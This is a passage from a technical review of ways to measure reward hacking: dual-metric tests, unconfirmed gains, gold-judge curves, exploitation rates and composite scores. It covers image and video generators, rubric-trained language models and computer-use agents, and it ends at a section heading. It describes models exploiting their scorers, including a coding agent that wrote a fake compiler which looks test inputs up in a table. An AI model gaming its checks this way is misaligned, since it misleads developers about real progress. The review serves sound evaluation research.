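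The researchers made the GenEval training prompts with the benchmark's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, even with the objects in reverse order. As a held-out check they generated images for the DrawBench prompts and applied five automatic scorers. Three were the learned rewards ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward. The others were an aesthetic predictor and DeQA, which rates image quality. Each reward had one run with a KL penalty and one without:

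| | Start | GenEval, no penalty | GenEval, with penalty | Text, no penalty | Text, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval accuracy | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | – | – | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Aesthetic | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 | 5.13 | 5.32 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 | 21.79 | 22.44 |
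| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 | 3.15 | 3.42 |

The two GenEval runs have identical GenEval accuracy, but their held-out scores differ. In the run without the penalty, all five held-out scores fell, and the example images are visibly worse. This run fails the strict rule, and it also fails the tolerant rule with any sensible margin.

The two rules give different results for the run with the penalty. ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward rose, but DeQA fell by 0.06 and Aesthetic by 0.14. The run fails if every score must rise, but passes if losses of up to 0.15 are allowed on these two scales. It would pass even the strict rule if ImageReward were the only benchmark, but not if Aesthetic were. The rules also give different results for the text run with the penalty, where the losses were smaller.

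The runs without a penalty give some idea of how serious these losses are. The penalised GenEval run lost about 5% as much on DeQA as the unpenalised run did, and about 30% as much on Aesthetic. For the text runs, the figures are 2% and 27%. Liu and colleagues describe image quality as "essentially unchanged", which seems right for DeQA and a little generous for Aesthetic. It would help to know how much each score varies between repeated tests of the same model.

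Unlike Gao and colleagues in the gold-reward experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty was not equivalent to early stopping. With a well-chosen penalty, the generator reached the same reward without losing image quality, but it needed longer training. This may be because GenEval's rules don't measure appearance. A generator can learn to count without making its pictures ugly, and the penalty discourages changes that the reward doesn't require. When the reward's errors are closely tied to the quality it is meant to measure, a penalty may be less able to separate the two.

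### New objects, new counts and another benchmark

DrawBench showed what the GenEval training made worse, but not whether the rise in GenEval accuracy was real. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts, a check that matters especially because GenEval's scoring sometimes differs from human judgments of whether an image is correct. Training a generator on 60 classes of object raised its accuracy on 20 other classes from 0.64 to 0.90. Training it to draw two, three or four objects raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48.

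These results make it unlikely that the generator had merely memorised arrangements of familiar objects. They are weaker evidence that it wasn't exploiting the detector, because the same kind of detector scored the new prompts. An exploit that made the detector report an extra giraffe might also work for an extra zebra. Bhatnagar's results, which include human checks of a GenEval-trained version of the same generator, are better evidence on this point.

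Liu and colleagues also ran the penalised GenEval model on a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training prompts:

| Category | Start | After GenEval training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the picture plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
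| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relationships | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The average of the seven categories rises from 0.524 to 0.594, so the strict rule accepts the gain. If every category had to rise, the run would fail by a hundredth of a point on texture. The average also makes the gain look broader than it is, because more than half of it comes from position in the picture plane. Seven of every 17 training prompts were about position, where the generator had been weakest, with a GenEval accuracy of 0.24. Bhatnagar's human checks showed the same concentration on position prompts. The training therefore produced a gain that transfers, but users who never specify position, such as one object to the left of another, would notice much less of it.

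### A reported fall that depends on the baseline

The HPSv3 experiment in the *FAIL* paper looks at first like a clear example of the second cell. The paper's method trains a discriminator network to tell the generator's images from 13,000 images made by a stronger generator, and trains the generator to fool it. For comparison, Ma and colleagues replaced the discriminator with HPSv3 and trained the generator to maximise that reward, once with reward gradients and once with reinforcement learning. They report that with reward gradients the HPSv3 score improved while UniGenBench and DPG-Bench scores "degrade significantly", and they call this characteristic reward hacking.

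| FLUX.1 Dev | HPSv3 | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.71 | 51.84 | 76.74 |
| After copying the 13,000 images | 9.28 | 58.22 | 80.34 |
| FAIL, no HPSv3 | 10.82 | 62.17 | 84.14 |
| HPSv3 alone, reward gradients | 12.21 | 58.50 | 82.15 |
| HPSv3 alone, reinforcement learning | 12.56 | 61.27 | 84.11 |
| HPSv3 gradients and FAIL together | 12.94 | 60.88 | 84.49 |

The fall is relative to the FAIL model, which scored 3.7 points higher on UniGenBench and 2.0 points higher on DPG-Bench. But the HPSv3 run did not start from the FAIL model. FAIL started from the version of FLUX that had learned to copy the 13,000 images, and the HPSv3 run probably did too. From that version, UniGenBench rose by 0.3 points and DPG-Bench by 1.8. From the original FLUX, both rose by more than 5. Neither score fell from either baseline, so the run passes the dual-metric test even under the strict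 rule.

This run probably should not have passed. Its example images have oversaturated colours and unnatural fine detail, and Ma and colleagues describe the hacking as severe. UniGenBench and DPG-Bench mostly test whether the image matches the prompt, so a garish picture with all the right objects can do well on both. If the examples are typical, this is a false pass, though nobody asked people to compare the images with the starting model's.

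The comparison with FAIL still shows what another use of the same training time could have achieved. If the HPSv3 run began from the copying model, its HPSv3 gain was almost twice FAIL's, but its UniGenBench gain was only a fourteenth of FAIL's. Reinforcement learning on HPSv3 reached a slightly higher reward than reward gradients did and kept more of the benchmark gains. That fits the hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to exploiting a scorer, although the evidence is a single pair of runs.

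The same paper reports a clearer fall. Ma and colleagues trained their own reward on pairs that set one of the 13,000 good images against one of the generator's, and then optimised it. The reward rose during training. With reinforcement learning, all the held-out scores were below those of the copying model after only 50 steps. UniGenBench fell from 58.22 to 55.81, DPG-Bench from 80.34 to 78.68, and HPSv3, used here as a held-out score, from 9.28 to 8.03. With reward gradients, UniGenBench rose to 59.76 at step 50 and then fell to 57.97 at step 400, the same pattern as in the gold-reward experiment but now in an image generator. Ma and colleagues blame the reward, which they consider too weak when trained on only 13,000 examples.

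### Video

Video generators can trade one kind of quality for another in more ways than image generators can. Frames can be sharp but jittery, or steady because hardly anything moves. Broad video benchmarks measure many of these aspects separately and combine them into a score that can hide such trade-offs.

*Helios* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast generator for long videos. The researchers tried adding VideoAlign's motion-quality score to its training, then abandoned the idea. They multiplied each example's contribution to the training loss by exp(r/β), where r is the motion-quality score, so an example that scored β higher than another counted about 2.7 times as much. They report that semantic and aesthetic scores fell and that the videos flickered severely.

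The damage is harder to see on the paper's own benchmark, where the total fell from 6.34 to 6.23 out of 10. The aesthetic and semantic scores stayed at 8 and 5, perhaps because the benchmark converts raw scores to whole numbers from 1 to 10, and rounding can hide a modest drop. The score for how well naturalness holds up over the length of a video fell from 7 to 4, but the score for amount of movement rose from 6 to 10 and made up for much of the loss. The higher movement score may itself be a result of the damage, because the benchmark estimates movement from changes between frames, which include flicker.

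The comparison lists no VideoAlign score for either model, so half of the dual-metric test is missing. If the reward did rise, a tolerant rule with a margin of 0.2 on the total would have accepted a generator that its developers rejected after watching the videos.

A similar cancellation shows up in Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*. They warn that a generator trained too hard on motion rewards may resort to flicker or camera shake, which agrees with what happened to Helios. As a baseline for their own method, they trained the small video generator Wan2.1-1.3B on VideoAlign with an existing version of GRPO and measured it on VBench:

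| VBench score | Start | After VideoAlign training |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 79.58 | 79.46 |
| Quality | 83.15 | 82.81 |
| Semantic | 65.31 | 66.06 |
| Aesthetic quality | 60.92 | 58.99 |
| Spatial relationships | 68.08 | 62.89 |
| Scene | 22.38 | 25.79 |

If the VideoAlign reward rose, as it normally does when a model is trained on it, this run belongs in the "flat" row of the table of outcomes. But the generator changed quite a lot, getting better at depicting the requested scene and worse at placing objects in relation to each other. The total also depends on how quality and semantics are weighted. The figures fit a formula that counts quality four times as much as semantics, and with equal weights the average of the two would have risen by 0.2 instead of falling by 0.1. Neither change is large enough to mean much, but under the strict rule the choice of weights decides whether the run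 passes.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, ran a more careful cross-check. They built a video reward from pass-or-fail labels for implausible physics and deformed bodies, and trained the generator HunyuanVideo on it. In a parallel run they trained the same generator on VideoAlign's motion-quality score. They then applied both rewards to both runs, together with a score for human fidelity from the benchmark VBench2 that neither run had optimised:

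| HunyuanVideo | VideoAlign motion quality | SoliReward | VBench2 human fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.10 | 4.56 | 0.843 |
| Trained on VideoAlign motion quality | 0.16 | 4.90 | 0.870 |
| Trained on SoliReward | 0.33 | 5.36 | 0.900 |

Each reward is optimised in one run and held out as a score in the other. All the scores rose in both runs, so both pass the strict test. The run trained on SoliReward even reached a higher VideoAlign score than the run trained on VideoAlign. If the VideoAlign score mostly reflected tricks specific to that scorer, training on another reward should not have raised it so much.

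Lian and colleagues nevertheless report that the VideoAlign-trained generator kept producing deformed bodies and violations of physical law. The pass could be false, but it could also be correct, because the test compares a generator with its starting point, and a generator can have fewer defects than before while still having many. To tell which, one would have to count the defects in a random sample of videos from before and after training.

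The same cross-check supports the earlier point that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to a reward's quality. It compared two versions of SoliReward, one of which was also trained to give similar scores to videos labeled "pass". The two versions predicted human labels with similar accuracy (77.6% and 78.3%), but the generators trained on them scored 0.869 and 0.900 on human fidelity.

### How much the margin decides

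The largest set of video comparisons comes from Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*. They trained HunyuanVideo 1.5 on VideoAlign 18 times, with four versions of GRPO, different KL penalties and two weightings of the reward. For each run they also report PickScore and CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches a text.

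VideoAlign rose in 16 of the 18 runs. CLIPScore rose in 13 of those 16, but PickScore in only five. The PickScore changes are tiny, however, and the verdicts depend almost entirely on the margin:

| Rule for PickScore (starting value 0.7397) | Runs that pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Must rise | 5 |
| May fall by up to 0.005 | 14 |
| May fall by up to 0.01 | 15 |

The results table has no error bars, so we can't tell whether a fall of 0.003 reflects a real loss or chance. An evaluator who picked the margin after seeing these results could have reached almost any conclusion. The same problem affects the paper's remark that, with equal weights, a KL penalty typically improves visual performance. With a fixed penalty, PickScore rose for two of the four methods and fell for the other two.

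The paper's preferred method does pass the strict test on both scores when the reward gives extra weight to prompt match. VideoAlign rose from 0.07 to 0.81, CLIPScore from 0.5409 to 0.5484 and PickScore from 0.7397 to 0.7420. In a study with 29 people and 32 prompts, its videos also beat those from the three other training methods in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the method and the aspect of quality. This is good evidence that the preferred method is the best of the four. But Zheng and colleagues did not include the original HunyuanVideo 1.5, so we can't tell from the human votes whether training improved on the starting model.

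### Trade-offs, joint rises and steady scores

A fall in the benchmark may be an acceptable trade-off rather than a sign that the developer was fooled. Someone who makes shop signs might reasonably accept a 0.07-point drop in Aesthetic score to raise text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. But a developer can describe almost any loss as a trade-off once it has happened. The explanation is much more convincing if the developer said before training which losses would be acceptable, which is another reason to fix the margin in advance.

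A fall doesn't show that the gain in reward was false, either. In Flow-GRPO's run without a penalty, the images got worse, but many of them may still have contained the right objects in the right places. Checking this requires a second measurement of the property the reward was supposed to improve, as well as a broad measurement of everything else. Bhatnagar's single run without a penalty suggests that some of the gain in prompt match may have been inflated as well.

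Both scores can rise without an improvement in true quality, because they may share a flaw. Suppose that the reward increases with prompt match and sharpness, and the benchmark increases with natural colour and sharpness. A generator that only sharpens its images, well beyond what people like, will raise both. Even several scores rising together can miss a loss. Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a penalty improved every quality score, but its images for each prompt became nearly identical.

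Work on language models has relied on the tolerant version of the test. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) introduced POWER-DL, a training method meant to resist reward hacking. Their key evidence that it does so includes gains on chat benchmarks and steady scores on academic tests. Steady academic scores rule out one kind of damage, in which a model learns to please a judge but forgets how to do mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that the chat gains are real. If the judge on a chat benchmark overrates long, confident answers, a model can learn to write them without getting worse at mathematics.

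So a steady benchmark score is evidence of a real gain only if a hack would have lowered it. Suppose half of all runs are real improvements and 80% of these pass the test. If 40% of the hacked runs also pass, a pass raises the probability of a real improvement from 50% to only 67%. If just 10% of the hacked runs pass, the probability rises to 89%.

An evaluator can estimate how often hacked runs would pass by producing a few on purpose, for example by removing the KL penalty and training for too long, and checking whether the benchmark falls. *Flow-GRPO* includes runs without the penalty, and all five held-out scores fell on both rewards. UniGenBench and DPG-Bench would do badly in a similar check for oversaturation, since both rose when HPSv3 training produced it in FLUX.

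## Measuring how much of a gain is inflation

A pass in the dual-metric test leaves open how much of the gain is real. If R is the optimised reward and Q is true quality on the same scale, the inflation in a training run is

ΔR − ΔQ

Nobody can measure Q exactly, so evaluators either substitute another measurement or find a comparison that avoids the subtraction. Some of the clearest attempts come from work on language models and computer-use agents, where it is easier to check whether an answer or an action was right than whether a picture is good.

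### The unconfirmed gain

The most direct approach is to replace true quality with the verdicts of an independent check. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, did this for computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. Every attempt at a task during training received two verdicts. One came from the judge that supplied the reward, a model that examines screenshots of the attempt. The other came from the fixed rules of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. If J is the share of attempts that the judge passes and G the share that the rules pass, then

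unconfirmed gain = ΔJ − ΔG

The researchers trained the same agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, for 75 steps with each of three judges, one of which, SeekJudge, was their own. The figures are averages over three groups of tasks, in percentage points:

| Judge supplying the reward | ΔJ | ΔG | Unconfirmed gain | J − G at start | J − G at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
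| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The agent improved by 30 points according to CUAJudge's verdicts, but by 5 according to the rules. OS-Themis has the smallest unconfirmed gain, but its pass rate also rose the least. The unconfirmed part makes up 31% of the rise in J for SeekJudge, 37% for OS-Themis and 83% for CUAJudge. Neither the size of the unconfirmed gain nor its share is a reliable basis for ranking SeekJudge against OS-Themis, because success rates in this study typically varied by about 2 points between repeated runs.

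The last two columns show why the formula subtracts changes instead of final levels. OS-Themis is a strict judge, and its pass rate ended training 13.9 points below the rules' pass rate, so comparing final pass rates would suggest no inflation. CUAJudge was strict at first and became lenient as the agent learned what it would accept, so its final gap of 17.7 points understates the inflation.

A gap in levels makes more sense when zero is a natural target. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the finished programs. For a database, for example, the visible tests try each type of query separately, and the hidden ones combine them. The paper's "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Each task has a reference program that passes both sets, so a gap of zero is attainable.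 But the hidden tests are also harder, so an agent that tried honestly and failed to make the parts work together gets the same kind of gap as one that cheated. One agent did cheat, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

The unconfirmed gain also measures only how much a judge overstates progress, not how well the training worked. CUAJudge overstated progress far more than OS-Themis did, but the agents trained with them improved by almost the same amount when scored by the rules. On new tasks, those agents succeeded 25.1% and 25.6% of the time, respectively.

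The subtraction is meaningful only because J and G are both pass rates on the same attempts. In the HPSv3 run from the *FAIL* paper, HPSv3 rose by 3.50 and UniGenBench by 6.66 relative to the original FLUX. These scores have different units, so the difference of −3.16 is not evidence that the reward understated the improvement, and the run's example images were in fact garish. For a learned reward, one could use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the score difference between old and new images into a predicted win rate, then subtract the win rate that people or a second judge report. This would require the scores to be on the scale used to fit the reward, and the predicted win rates to be roughly accurate before any optimisation.

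Even on a common scale, the rule-based check can be wrong. In a separate test on about 1,000 attempts, Wan and colleagues found 71 where a strong model acting as judge disagreed with the rules. A person rechecked these without knowing which verdict came from the model and which from the rules, and agreed with the model on 48. The rules were therefore wrong on at least about 5% of the attempts, which is enough to explain an unconfirmed gain of 4 points, but not one of 25. SeekJudge also had an advantage over its rivals in this comparison, because the researchers had fitted the last step of its scoring to about 1,000 attempts labelled by the same rules used as the check.

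An independent check can also get worse as the model gets better. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied programs that compare a model's answer to a math problem with the known solution. These programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because the answer was in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers from stronger models.

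Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 50% to 70% and the training judge is perfect. A check that misses 14% of correct answers throughout would show a rise from 43% to 60.2%, leaving 2.8 points of the gain unconfirmed. If the check missed 5% at the start and 14% at the end, it would show a rise from 47.5% to 60.2%, and 7.3 of the 20 points would look like inflation even though the whole gain was real. An evaluator can test for a change in the miss rate by having people review a sample of the disagreements between the judge and the check from the start and end of training.

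### Following the whole training curve

The unconfirmed gain compares two moments, so it can miss a peak between them, and the fitted curves from the gold-reward experiment suggest there will be one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring throughout training. They trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted fraction met. Every 20 steps, both this proxy judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. The gold judge costs 20 times as much, so the researchers did not train on it.

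With P(t) for the proxy score at step t and G(t) for the gold score, two quantities describe the curve:

gap(t) = P(t) − G(t)

loss from peak(t) = highest G up to step t − G(t)

Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. According to the gold judge, the model was worse at step 600 than at step 240. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

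Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A fixed difference in strictness moves a whole curve up or down, but it can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises, so that divergence is the evidence of hacking.

The full curves also show differences between training methods that other numbers hide. The paper's remedy is to drop a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single trick pays off every time. This table compares ordinary training with a version that drops about half:

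| | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Reward on training questions, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

The two methods reach nearly the same training reward and peak quality, but they differ in how much of that quality they keep as training continues. A developer who can run a gold judge and stop at the peak would gain little from the remedy.

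The medical results are less certain than the science ones. Nearly every number comes from a single run, and one of the few repeats failed to reproduce a gain. With a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the late gold score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. A 2-point advantage for the larger model could therefore be chance. The 3-point fall from the medical peak may also be slightly exaggerated, because the highest of 30 noisy measurements tends to overstate the true score. Neither problem probably explains much of a 21-point fall.

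A more basic problem is that the gold judge's errors might also change during training. If it penalized headings and lists more than people do, and the model used them more and more, the gold curve would fall even if true quality did not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and examined the model's answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit. That makes a real decline much more likely, although no human graders confirmed it.

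They also broke down the disagreements by criterion. *Overclaim* is the share of criteria that the proxy accepts and the gold judge rejects, and *underclaim* is the reverse, so

gap = overclaim − underclaim

At step 600 of the medical run, the proxy judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria that award points and the gold judge accepted 48.7%. The 39-point gap is the 41.5% overclaim minus the 2.5% underclaim. It is smaller than the 44 points above because this count leaves out criteria that deduct points. The errors almost all favour the model, whereas two erratic judges could have produced the same gap with many errors in both directions.

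### The share of new credits that are wrong

Overclaim includes mistakes that the proxy judge was already making before training. To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, look only at criteria that the judge has just started to accept. They saved the model every 25 training steps. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge, which they call the verifier, accepts it at one checkpoint but did not accept it at the previous one. A reference panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then grades the same answers:

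exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria. All three panel members reject four of them, and only two members reject another three. The exploitation rate is 40% because it counts only unanimous rejections. A majority vote would have made it 70%. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the strict rule deliberately, so their figures are lower bounds relative to the panel's judgments.

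Qwen2.5-7B was trained with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

| Verifier | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
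| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the model's apparent gains between checkpoints were ones that no panel member would credit, even though the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, this model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

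The breakdown by criterion also shows which mistakes the model exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In 35%, the verifier inferred something the answer did not state, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

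The starting values are harder to interpret than the trend. Even without training, a model that answers the same question twice will gain some credits and lose others by chance, most often on borderline criteria. Comparing those two answers would therefore give an exploitation rate well above zero, but the researchers don't report this baseline. The rate also doesn't measure the amount of inflation, since 65% of a hundred new credits is fewer than 40% of a thousand.

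Comparing the verifier with the panel cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out, because both apply the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, where the exploitation rate stayed low, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without one. Completeness had risen by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something in the answer, so longer answers could earn more points, and few criteria penalised padding or errors.

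A panel of three leading commercial models is also expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a measure that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how much less probable it would find those answers without the rubric in view:

self-internalisation gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

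The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs it tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. It could therefore help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain is inflation.

Neither measure transfers easily to the usual image rewards, such as PickScore and HPSv3, which each give one number for the whole image and have no criteria to count or written rubric to show the generator. The exploitation rate would suit a reward built on a checklist like UniGenBench's.

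### Comparing methods at the same reward

For rewards like PickScore, one can avoid the problem of units by holding the reward fixed. Train two methods until both reach the same reward r, and compare them on a second score:

advantage of A over B = B-score of A at reward r − B-score of B at reward r

Both terms now come from the same scorer, so subtracting one from the other is valid whatever units the scorer uses. The subtraction compares two curves of gold reward against proxy reward, like those in the gold-reward experiment, at a single point.

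Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, used this to test a method named SGPO. It applies the preference reward only in the middle of the image-generation process, when the main shapes are forming. In the last steps it rewards staying close to the original model's output, which should work somewhat like a KL penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SGPO and six rival methods, stopped each when its aesthetic score was near 6.0, and compared the results on 12 other metrics. These are some of the figures:

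| Model | Aesthetic score (optimised) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.646 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.653 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 0.643 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.829 | 0.276 | 0.640 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 0.517 |

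These methods have similar aesthetic scores, with TDPO slightly ahead, but TDPO is far behind on ImageReward and diversity. SGPO comes first or second on all 12 other metrics.

The methods' aesthetic scores match only approximately. Measured from the starting model, TDPO's aesthetic gain was 23% larger than SGPO's, so some of its losses may come from optimizing the reward further. DPOK and D3PO are the fairer comparison because their aesthetic scores are within 0.01 of SGPO's, and SGPO beats both on all 12 metrics. That is a strong result for SGPO, at least at this reward level. Yan and colleagues also compared the methods at other levels and report that SGPO's other scores held up well until its aesthetic score approached 7.

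Comparing methods at equal reward shows which one loses least on other metrics, but even that method's gain may be partly inflated. To judge that, the comparison must also include the starting model. In Yan and colleagues' results, the starting model beats SGPO, the best of the seven methods, by small margins on 4 of the 10 metrics reported for both, including HPSv2. SGPO therefore lost a little on some scores in raising the aesthetic one.

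### Composite scores

With a dozen metrics, someone has to decide how to weigh them, and a composite score settles this in advance with a formula. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, take three learned rewards, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, divide each by its value for the starting model, and average the results:

gold score = ⅓ × (HPSv2 / HPSv2₀ + ImageReward / ImageReward₀ + UnifiedReward / UnifiedReward₀)

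The starting model scores 1 by definition. The researchers used this to compare ordinary Flow-GRPO training with their own version, which repairs a safeguard against overly large updates. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three different rewards, without a KL penalty:

| Optimised reward (value before training) | Flow-GRPO: reward | Flow-GRPO: gold score | GRPO-Guard: reward | GRPO-Guard: gold score |
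|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (0.63) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Text accuracy (0.58) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore (21.5) | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |

The rewards in each row are nearly equal, so this is also an equal-reward comparison, and GRPO-Guard does better in all three rows. Its gold score still falls by 11% when it is trained on GenEval.

But percentages like that one are arbitrary, because learned rewards have no natural zero. In the Flow-GRPO run on GenEval, ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.85, a drop of 20%. Adding 10 to every ImageReward score would shrink the drop to 2% and raise the composite from 0.84 to 0.90. ImageReward has an outsized influence on the composite because its starting value is close to zero. Dividing each score's change by that score's normal spread across images before averaging would avoid this.

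The problem is more serious in the PickScore row. The composite rose to 1.16 under Flow-GRPO, yet Wang, Liang and colleagues point out that the model drew nearly identical faces whatever the random seed, and gave people distorted bodies. All three components rate one image at a time, so they can't measure similarity between faces in different images. The distorted bodies could have lowered the scores, but evidently had little effect. The paper's human evaluation covered only the GenEval and text runs, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the images from the PickScore run.

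Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, build the optimised reward into the composite. Their method, also called GDRO, trains on groups of images generated and scored in advance. They compared it with Flow-GRPO on the generator FLUX.1, using two rewards, text accuracy and GenEval. For text accuracy, the corrected score is

corrected score = r × (û − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the optimised reward, between 0 and 1, and û is the average of three UnifiedReward ratings, each from 1 to 5, for prompt match, coherence and style. The researchers subtract 3 because û mostly falls between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 only to make the graphs easier to draw. If training raises r but makes the images worse, û falls, which lowers the product.

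They also asked people. For 20 sets of four images, 21 participants picked a winner on text accuracy, on prompt match and on general quality. Each set had one image from the untrained FLUX.1, one from GDRO and one each from two stages of Flow-GRPO training. Participants could also declare a tie among the three trained models. That makes 420 votes on each question:

| Model | Text reward | Corrected score | Wins on text accuracy | Wins on prompt match | Wins on quality |
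|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, untrained | 0.58 | 0.449 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 0.570 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 0.548 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained for longer | 0.95 | 0.481 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| Tie among the trained models | – | – | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

(The formula and the published ratings give 0.565 for GDRO instead of 0.570, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

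With longer training, Flow-GRPO's reward rose from 0.87 to 0.95, while its share of quality wins fell from 17.86% to 8.09%. People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained models, so they noticed little benefit from the extra reward. Wang, Chen and colleagues' examples suggest that the reward rose because Flow-GRPO learned to make the lettering large and upright, which the text reader that supplies the reward handles well. The lettering eventually crowded out the rest of the picture. The same text reader has trouble with slanted lettering and gave one correctly spelled GDRO image only 0.50.

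The two Flow-GRPO models produce similar images and competed in the same vote, so they may have taken votes from each other. But even together they won only 26% of the quality votes, fewer than the untrained model alone. The votes come from just 20 sets of images, so the percentages could shift with a different sample.

The corrected score falls from 0.548 to 0.481 with the longer training, which matches people's judgment that this training did harm. It also ranks GDRO first. But it ranks the heavily hacked model above the untrained one, even though the untrained one won four times as many quality votes. Someone who cares mainly about legible text might accept that ranking, but it depends on the constant 3. Between the untrained and the hacked model, r rose by 63% and û − 3 fell by 31%, so their product rose. With 3.1 in place of 3, the untrained model would have ranked higher, and the meaning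 of the ratings gives no reason to prefer either constant.

For the runs trained on GenEval, the researchers left the prompt-match rating out of û. GenEval prompts name only a few objects and their attributes, so a picture that has lost all its background detail still matches the prompt perfectly. The prompt-match rating rose slightly as Flow-GRPO's GenEval reward went from 0.85 to 0.89 and its images became close to flat drawings.

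The composite detects the hacking only because it omits the prompt-match rating. The corrected score falls from 0.476 to 0.464 between those two stages, but it would have risen from 0.507 to 0.509 if the rating had been included. Wang, Chen and colleagues could justify the omission because they had seen how the images were deteriorating. An evaluator with an unfamiliar reward would have to find out how the generator exploits it before knowing which terms to include in the formula.

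## When the second score shares the errors of the first

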